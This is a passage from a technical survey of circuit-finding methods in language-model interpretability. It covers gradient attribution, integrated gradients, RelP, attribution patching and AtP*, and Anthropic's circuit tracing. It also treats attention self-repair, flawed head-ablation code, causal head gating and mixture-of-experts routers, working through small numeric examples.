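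On the task of picking the right name, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Yet EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the patching effects on every task. Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and that its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the patching ranking than EAP's did. Its advantage was limited to roughly the 50 most important edges. Scores can correlate highly with patching effects over tens of thousands of edges and still miss one edge that the circuit needs to work.

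EAP-IG has another advantage when the measured quantity is the KL divergence from the model's normal output. That divergence is at its minimum, 0, when the model is intact, so its gradient there is 0 for every edge. A single derivative on the original prompt therefore gives no information, but derivatives on the blended prompts do. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing the knowledge in language models, uses EAP-IG to find circuits and gives saturation as the reason for not using the plain gradient.

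### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated runs. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant when computing derivatives.

The Llama 3 models use the activation function SiLU, f(x) = x × σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at x = −1.28. Its slope there is 0, so the plain gradient gives the input a score of 0. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, here 0.22, and uses it as the slope. Multiplying by x gives a score of −0.28, the full difference between f(x) and f(0). Applied to SiLU by itself, integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give the same score, because the average slope between 0 and x is f(x)/x.

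The match depends on the baseline. If the second prompt puts the input at 1 instead of 0, the true change in f is −1.01. RelP multiplies the change in input, −2.28, by the same 0.22 and gets −0.50, about half the true value. The plain gradient still gives 0.

RelP treats other nonlinear steps similarly. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds this divisor constant, along with the attention weights. Many MLPs multiply two signals that depend on the same input, and there RelP halves the derivative. For example, if h = (2x)(3x) and x = 1, then h is 6 and its derivative is 12. Multiplying the derivative by x would assign 12, twice the actual output. Halving it gives 6, with 3 for each signal. Integrated gradients make the same equal split in the chain circuit, with the same drawback.

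Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, using eight models with up to seven billion parameters. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effects of activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention block outputs.

They also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, using both methods to score sparse autoencoder features. The two methods found circuits of similar faithfulness, but integrated gradients needed ten steps and RelP only one backward pass. RelP can therefore rank components with little compute, but these results do not show that it finds components with hidden roles, because a few large effects can dominate a correlation.

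### Neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues used both methods to test a common belief that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful. An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a second matrix to produce its output vector. Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of the output vector as a neuron, but Arora and colleagues scored the activations instead. They expected the activations to work better because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and does not act on the output coordinates.

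Their main experiments used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentences that test subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each prompt was paired with a second one that changed the number of the subject, and they measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each kind of sentence, they averaged the scores over 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring components and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They mean-ablated the components outside the circuit.

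With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and a leftover score near 0. RelP did better in almost every setting, although it did not help with autoencoder features of the residual stream. The advantage also held when there was no second prompt and the scores used a baseline of zero.

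Explaining how the neurons are connected takes far more parts. Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 edges between the top 1,000 neurons. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8. It used RelP but blocked derivatives from passing through intermediate MLPs, so that each edge score measured only a direct effect, as the link scores of Bushnaq and colleagues do. RelP without this block did worse, as did integrated gradients with ten steps.

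Arora and colleagues also examined individual circuits in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this task, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the top prediction for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

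These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer, but a factor of −4 is much stronger than ablation and may push activations far outside their normal range. A test of a single neuron that responds to phrases about state capitals used milder factors, from 0 (ablation) to 2. For most of 50 such questions, scaling this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

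Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 so that researchers could compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. Here the components are whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from each method's ranking and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1:

error = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk,

where Cₖ contains a fraction k of the model's edges. Lower values are better, and a circuit that outperforms the full model also counts as inaccurate. Arora and colleagues added RelP to the published results for Llama 3.1. ARC is a set of science questions with an easy and a hard part.

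| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Interpolated activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

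Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing method on this benchmark, but its average is tied with that of plain EAP, which uses a single ordinary gradient. RelP has the lowest error on three tasks, though it is tied for lowest on two of them. The comparison may also slightly favor RelP, because Arora and colleagues report only its best-performing variant.

Both versions of integrated gradients have a higher average error than the plain gradient. This may be due to the interaction error seen in the small circuits, which could outweigh the correction for curvature if curvature matters little for whole heads and MLPs in this model. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. On GPT-2 small, by contrast, EAP-IG clearly did better on several tasks, so the best attribution method depends on the model and on the kind of component.

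### A linear stand-in for the model

RelP changes only the derivatives. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also replace the components. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any token. The largest versions have 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

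The reconstruction has an average error of about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the research model with the transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the model gets right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to avoid trivial predictions.

To analyse one prompt, they build a closer stand-in. They add the reconstruction errors back as constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values the original model computed. The stand-in then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. A link from feature s to feature t has the score

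link(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is a fixed weight for this prompt, which sums over all direct routes from s to t. These routes can pass through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through other features. The incoming links of a feature add up to its input, apart from constants.

Freezing removes both sources of error from the individual links. Doubling aₛ doubles the link, so there is no curvature, and the weight does not depend on other features, so there is no interaction. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and ablation would therefore all give the same score for a link. Longer routes are still nonlinear, because each feature switches on only when its input exceeds a threshold.

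In the chain circuit, freezing the attention pattern hides one component's contribution. Suppose component 1 makes an attention head attend to the right word and component 2 supplies the information that the head copies, so that F = 6m₁m₂. Freezing the attention pattern fixes m₁ at 1 in the formula, which leaves F = 6m₂. Component 2 then gets a score of 6 and component 1 gets 0. These scores add up to the logit of 6, but removing component 1 from the original circuit lowers the logit to 0.

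Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but does not show why the model attends to that word. Simpler models attend to the earlier "Sally" because it also follows "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to features on the letter B, but not to the steps that identify 1945 as the correct year.

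Frozen normalisation can also hide effects. Suppose the residual stream is the vector (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6. Removing a component that supplied the 4 leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the normalised first coordinate rises to 1. If the divisor is frozen at 5, that coordinate stays at 0.6, and the component appears to have no effect on it.

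On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer give a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, while a cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it may also leave out real intermediate steps, as the transcoder in the earlier toy model did.

### Perturbing the original model

The stand-in may work differently from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat its graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original. They usually group related features and set each activation to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger change than ablation.

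Haiku's graph for the prompt "36+59=" has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers that end in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left most of the size route intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. On a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the "sport" features or the Jordan features strongly affected the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group of features. This supports the graph's depiction of the two routes as parallel.

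These tests are weaker than they may appear. In the experiments with grouped features, Ameisen and colleagues often chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they kept the attention patterns frozen in the original model. They acknowledge that a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass under these conditions, because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced the link. The tests are informative about indirect effects. If the graph shows feature A activating B and B activating C, changing A could still affect C in a way the graph does not predict.

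They also measured the agreement more systematically in the research model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the changes in later features. The graph's estimates of influence, which include indirect routes, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. The comparison ignores signs, so it does not test whether the graph distinguishes features that activate others from those that suppress them. The estimated influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablation better than direct links alone did.

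Another test compared how activations in the stand-in and the original changed after the same intervention. One layer later, the two vectors of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original's change, a similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer would come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

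The errors grew over later layers, especially errors in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible. A long route through the graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, even though every link is exact in the stand-in.

### Exact for the stand-in, wrong about the model

The stand-in's perfect match with the original on the unmodified prompt is little evidence that the two respond alike to ablation. A function that always returned the same logits would match just as well. Likewise, 6m₂ equals 6m₁m₂ when both masks are 1, and the two formulas differ only when m₁ changes. To expose the error, a test has to change something that the stand-in treats as fixed.

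Rezaei Jafari and colleagues test RelP against activation patching in the original model, which lets attention and normalisation respond. The correlation of 0.956 in GPT-2 Large is therefore evidence that a linear approximation can predict real patching effects for MLP outputs on one task. Arora and colleagues also test their circuits by ablation in the original model, but this measures a whole circuit at once, so it does not show that each score is right.

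The agreement that Ameisen and colleagues report is narrower, because they froze attention in both models. Their graphs leave out the influence that passes through changes in attention. One could measure this influence by ablating each feature in the original model twice, once with the attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change, and taking the difference between the two results.

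## Attention heads, where gradients and ablations can both mislead

An attention head selects which earlier tokens to take information from, and the stand-in models of Ameisen and colleagues hold that selection fixed. If the selection can change, gradients often understate its importance, because the function that turns attention scores into weights is nearly flat over much of its range. Ablation does not depend on slopes, but it can also mislead, because other scores or heads may make up for the missing one, or the ablation code may remove something other than the head.

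### A nearly flat softmax

At each token position, a head computes an attention score aⱼ for every position j up to and including the current one. The score is the inner product of the current position's query vector and position j's key vector. Softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, converts these scores into attention weights sⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

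Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a fast estimate of what activation patching would do. If an activation equals a on the original prompt and a′ on a second prompt, the estimated effect of swapping in a′ is

(a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the derivatives for every component. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to the connections between components.

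Suppose a head attends to only two positions and the logit is F = 6s₁, because only the first position holds the right information. On the original prompt, a₁ = 6 and a₂ = 0. With two positions, the first weight is

s₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(a₂ − a₁)) = 0.9975,

so the logit is 5.99. On the second prompt, a₁ is −6 and the weight is 0.0025. Patching a₁ therefore lowers the logit by 5.97. The derivative at the original prompt is

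∂F/∂a₁ = 6s₁(1 − s₁) = 0.0148,

and attribution patching gives −12 × 0.0148 = −0.18, which is too small by a factor of more than 30.

The derivative is correct. Raising a₁ from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.01 to the logit, because the weight is already almost 1. Starting from the second prompt doesn't help, since the curve is just as flat at −6. Almost all of the change happens between these two points, which is why integrated gradients work well here. Averaging the derivative over five evenly spaced points between −6 and 6 gives an effect of 5.90. Integrated gradients on gates in the query and key matrices also cross the steep part of the curve, because the attention scores are all 0 when those gates are at 0 (assuming the matrices have no biases) and grow as the gates open.

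Nanda compared attribution patching with actual patching on the name task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them by patching.

### AtP* and two kinds of false negative

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied where this approach fails in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with false negatives, components that matter but receive a low estimate. Patching the top-ranked components exposes any false positives among them. But a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, too many to patch every one with a low estimate.

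They found two common causes. One is the saturated softmax. Their fix is to recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and to use a gradient only for the rest of the network:

Σₖ (sₖ′ − sₖ) × ∂F/∂sₖ.

In the example above, only s₁ affects the logit, so this gives (0.0025 − 0.9975) × 6 = −5.97. The result is exact because the logit is linear in the weights. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

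The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so patching the component changes the output by 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the derivatives that pass through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the component's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum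 is 11, and dividing it by 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

Adding both fixes to attribution patching gives the method AtP*. In Pythia-12B, blocking layers raised the rank of some neurons that had been ranked low. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused their low rank. Such cancellations tend to be specific to one pair of prompts, so the second fix helps less when results are averaged over many pairs.

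AtP* may miss some components that matter, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components it ranks low. They use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. This check assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that AtP* corrects only the nonlinearity next to the patched component, while most of the error comes from the rest of the network. In three model families, they found that the curvature of the full network's response was between 2 and 66 times as large as the local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They therefore add the second-order term of a Taylor expansion, where δ is the change in the activation:

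δ × F′(a) + ½δ² × F″(a).

They consider the simple estimate unreliable when the second term is about as large in size as the first, or larger.

In the two-score example, the ratio is about 6, so the warning works. But the corrected estimate is −1.24, only a fifth of the true effect, because the second derivative is also small where the curve is flat. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing large changes into several steps and correcting the estimate at each one. In the example, five steps give −5.95. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

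All of these corrections are meant to predict the effect of patching a single component. If the rest of the network compensates for that component, the effect is small, so even a perfect estimate of it would be small.

### Two attention scores that compensate for each other

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the softmax itself can cause this. If two positions hold similar information and both have large weights, lowering one attention score moves its weight to the other position, so the head's output hardly changes. They call this attention self-repair.

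The derivative of the softmax explains the effect on gradients. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the weight sⱼ. Then

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

With two positions, the derivative with respect to the first score is s₁s₂(g₁ − g₂). It is close to 0 if either weight, s₁ or s₂, is close to 0, which is saturation. It is also close to 0 if g₁ and g₂ are nearly equal, even when both are large, which is self-repair.

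Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0. The first two hold the same useful information and the third holds none, so the logit is F = 6(s₁ + s₂) = 5.98, where s₁ and s₂ are the first two attention weights. Ablating the first score by setting it to 0 lowers the logit by 0.02, because nearly all of its weight goes to the second position. Ablating both scores makes the three weights equal and lowers the logit by 1.98, about 50 times the sum of the single effects. The backup circuit has the same structure as this example.

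Edin and colleagues keep the ordinary attention weights in the forward pass but compute the derivatives through softmax(a/2), as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) writes the rule. Dividing the attention scores *a* by a temperature of 2 makes the weights more even. In the example, this raises the third position's weight in the backward pass from 0.003 to 0.039. Since that position contributes nothing to the logit, the derivative now reflects more of what would be lost if weight moved there.

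| Method | Effect for one attention score | Sum for both |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary gradient × 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 × 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Joint ablation | – | 1.98 |

The adjusted gradient is more than five times the ordinary one but still accounts for less than a third of the joint effect. Edin and colleagues chose the rule by experiment rather than deriving it from the joint effect. In their tests on real models, it came closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of ablating the two largest attention scores together.

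They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on their thresholds. They looked at the most influential 1 per cent of attention weights and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and similar g values. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

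### What the adjusted gradient improves

The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), uses the temperature rule and, like RelP, freezes the normalisation divisors and halves the derivatives where two signals multiply. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, where higher is better.

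| Method | Mean over 11 combinations of model and task | Names, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 1.09 |

GIM had the highest value in ten of the eleven combinations. The exception was the name task on GPT-2, where patching every edge individually reached 2.30. But faithfulness rises above 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the answer. A mean of 2.13 is therefore evidence that GIM separates helpful components from harmful ones, not that its circuits behave like the model. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance of faithfulness from 1, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, since they ranked edges by signed values for the first measure and by absolute values for the second.

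It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the temperature rule. Edin and colleagues left out one change at a time in a test that took less compute. They scored input tokens and measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed the highest-scoring ones. With Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.72. It scored 0.47 without the halving rule, 0.49 without frozen normalisation, and still 0.72 without the temperature rule. The temperature rule helped more in some other cases, such as Qwen-2.5 3B on hate-speech detection, where removing it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50. In a few cases the method did better without it.

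The halving rule can also be wrong, because it assumes that a component has an equal effect on both signals, such as a head's queries and keys. If a component affects only the queries, the ordinary derivative is already right, and halving it gives half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for such components.

Edin and colleagues also discuss whether a gradient should estimate the joint effect at all, and conclude that this depends on the causal question. If an engineer sets only one of the two attention scores in the example to 0, the result is a drop of 0.02, so the adjusted gradient's 0.28 is 14 times too large. If the engineer instead removes an earlier component that both keys depend on, both scores change and the joint effect is the relevant one. GIM is always computed as if all the interacting scores change. They call this assumption naive, because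 the number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, and it is hard to know which scores a given ablation will affect.

### Heads with backups

Whole heads can compensate for each other, just as attention scores can. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output on the name task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three changes the right name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

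The study then measured how well different methods identified the eight backups among 141 heads. A random ranking would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means every backup ranks above every other head.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with blocked layers | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing the three main heads | 0.941 |

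The first four methods use the model with the main heads in place, when the backup heads contribute little. The last method exposes the backup heads, but its result depends on which heads are removed first. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave a result of only about 0.40.

Integrated gradients on gates may not give the low value that EAP-IG does. EAP-IG blends two prompts and leaves every head in place throughout. If each head had a gate and all the gates rose together from 0, the backups would be active while the main heads were still weak, as in the backup circuit, where both components score 3. Nobody seems to have tested this on the name task. But learned gates could keep the backups inactive, because training might close their gates while the main heads are intact.

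### When the code removes the wrong numbers

The methods so far assume that code meant to ablate a head removes only that head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program for GPT-2 small that did not do this. The model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and each head produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins the 12 outputs into 768 numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix. The program set 64 of the 768 resulting numbers to 0 after this multiplication, when every number already contained contributions from all the heads.

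A block with two heads that produce one number each shows the difference. Let the outputs of the heads be h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, and let the output matrix compute

y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂.

The intact output is (3, 4). Ablating head 1 means setting h₁ to 0, which gives (2, 1). The faulty method sets y₁ to 0 instead and gives (0, 4). It leaves head 1's contribution to y₂ in place and deletes part of head 2's contribution.

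Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The results of the faulty and corrected methods had a correlation of r = 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The correlation is the stronger evidence, because two unrelated lists of five heads out of 144 would share no heads about 84 per cent of the time.

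The mistake is easy to make because editing the output of a whole attention block is simpler than editing the input to its output matrix. Huang took the faulty version from existing code rather than writing it for the comparison, but did not survey how many published results depend on the same error. A programmer can catch the error before running any experiment with a simple check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers at the input to the output matrix.

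Huang also explains why accuracy is a poor measure for these experiments. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right and none of the examples in an addition task. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0, and when accuracy is near 100 per cent, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its top prediction. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall in both cases.

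### Comparing heads with suitable controls

When heads are picked from 144 for their large effects, some of those effects may be due to chance. To guard against this, Huang split 200 copying examples in half before measuring anything, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects again on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This shows that the ranking does not depend on the particular words, but it may not hold for other kinds of text, because the same program generated both halves.

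On the second half, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang compared this figure with two kinds of control:

- Random controls consisted of five heads drawn from the whole model. Over 1,000 draws, their average effect was 0.029.
- Layer-matched controls replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. Their average effect was 0.051.

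None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. Layer matching mattered because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where ablation might do more damage whatever the head's function. The controls needed no extra model runs, since Huang had already measured the effect of every head.

The heads could still be important for language in general rather than for copying in particular, because ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers on the addition task, by about 0.27 on average. The difference of 0.139 between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but 7.8 per cent of such sets would be expected to match it. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056, and the chance of a random set matching it rose to 27.4 per cent.

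In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the selected heads did affect copying much more than addition. The difference was 0.492, and no random set of heads matched it. But addition is a weak control in both models because neither can do it. A task the model performs well would better test whether the heads are specific to copying.

Huang distinguishes three claims about a component: that its effect exceeds that of suitable controls, that it makes a specific causal contribution, and that a given explanation describes what it computes. The results for GPT-2 small establish only the first. They all come from zero ablation, and a different replacement value might change them.

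Controls can also test a particular alternative explanation. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examines sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. If these heads matter only because they attend to the image, ablating other heads with similar attention to it should do as much damage. The study therefore compared them with random heads matched on both layer and attention to the image, and none of the effects disappeared. It first used 20 random sets per comparison, which cannot give a p-value below 1/21 (about 0.048), then repeated the layer-matched comparison with 250 sets for two settings.

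### Gates fitted to whole heads

Measuring each head separately misses the effects of combinations, and 144 heads have far too many combinations to test them all. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits gates for all the heads at once. Each gate multiplies its head's output before the output matrix, which is the correct place according to Huang's audit. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates to make the correct text in a dataset as probable as possible.

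If a head makes no difference to the task, this objective does not determine its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point. One fit adds a small pressure to open the gates, giving values G⁺, and the other a small pressure to close them, giving G⁻. They classify heads by comparing G⁺ and G⁻.

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
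| Facilitating | high | high | worse performance |
| Interfering | low | low | better performance |
| Irrelevant | high | low | none |

Nam and colleagues fit one gate per head for the whole dataset, aiming for good performance, so a head that hurts performance gets a gate near 0. In parameter decomposition, gates vary from token to token and have to preserve the original output, so that head's gate would stay open because removing the head changes the output. Nam and colleagues read the heads' roles directly from the fitted gate values and do not use integrated gradients, so their method describes a head's role in a task but does not divide one prediction among the heads.

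It can detect some roles that integrated gradients miss. In the hidden-role circuit, F = −3m₁ + 6m₁m₂, component 1 has an integrated gradient of 0. But the logit is highest when both gates are fully open, so a successful fit would keep both open even under slight pressure to close them, and both components would count as facilitating.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using datasets of mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. To test the heads' roles, they started from the network with gates G⁺ and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Switching off facilitating heads made the right text less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads had almost no effect. Because these ablations took place in the gated network, they do not measure what each head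 does when all the others have their normal strength.

The results also agreed with those from activation patching. Heads that patching had linked to in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt) or to abstract patterns had clearly higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 10 or 20 times per task and used each head's highest score, since one fit may miss a head that another finds.

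In one extension, they fitted gates to remove one ability while keeping another. They gave the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model tasks such as forming plurals, with either ten examples or a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When plurals were the sixth task and the gates had to preserve learning from examples, accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 to 0 with instructions. When the gates instead had to preserve the ability to follow instructions, accuracy fell to 0 with examples, but also fell to 21 per cent with instructions. The two abilities therefore depend on partly different heads, though how well they separate varies by task.

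### What a fitted gate leaves open

The roles of individual heads were unstable. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits from different random starts. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in at least one fit | Facilitating in every fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% |
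| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task. The backup circuit shows how this would produce unstable roles. Both gates go to 1 when the fit favors open gates, but when it favors closed gates, one can go to 0 as long as the other stays at 1, and the random start determines which. In some fits component 1 is facilitating and component 2 is irrelevant, and in others the roles are reversed. Over ten fits, each component would probably count as facilitating at least once, but not in all ten.

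However, unreliable optimisation could produce the same pattern, so the percentages cannot distinguish the two explanations. One test would be to take pairs of heads that seem to replace each other across fits and ablate them in the original model, separately and then together. If they are backups for each other, ablating both should do much more damage than the two single ablations.

A good result with the fitted gates shows that the open heads are sufficient for the task when the others are turned down to their fitted values, but not that the closed heads are irrelevant in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that small circuits fitted with masks equal to the gates could fail completely when an adversary partly restored the other components. Nam and colleagues report no such test and acknowledge that their method does not explain what a head computes or why it matters.

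A high G⁻ does not prove that a head is necessary, either. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same two sets of gates to correct overconfident errors, and interprets heads that stay active under pressure to close as necessary for the task. By this rule, one component of the backup circuit would count as necessary even though removing it from the intact circuit leaves the logit at 6. It is necessary only after the other component's gate has closed.

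## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router acts as a built-in gate, because only the experts it picks run. An attention head, by contrast, runs on every token, whatever gate a researcher later attaches to it. The router's choice changes abruptly, which makes MoE models a hard case for any method based on derivatives.

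### What a router gate means

The router multiplies the token's vector h by a learned matrix to give each expert i a score zᵢ. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ × Eᵢ(h).

The sum covers only the selected experts, and a softmax over their scores gives the weights gᵢ. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer.

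The router weight gᵢ lies between 0 and 1, like the parameter-decomposition gates that Bushnaq and colleagues train. If gᵢ is 0, the expert does not run. A parameter-decomposition gate instead estimates whether the model needs a subcomponent, and the original model runs that subcomponent even if its gate is 0.

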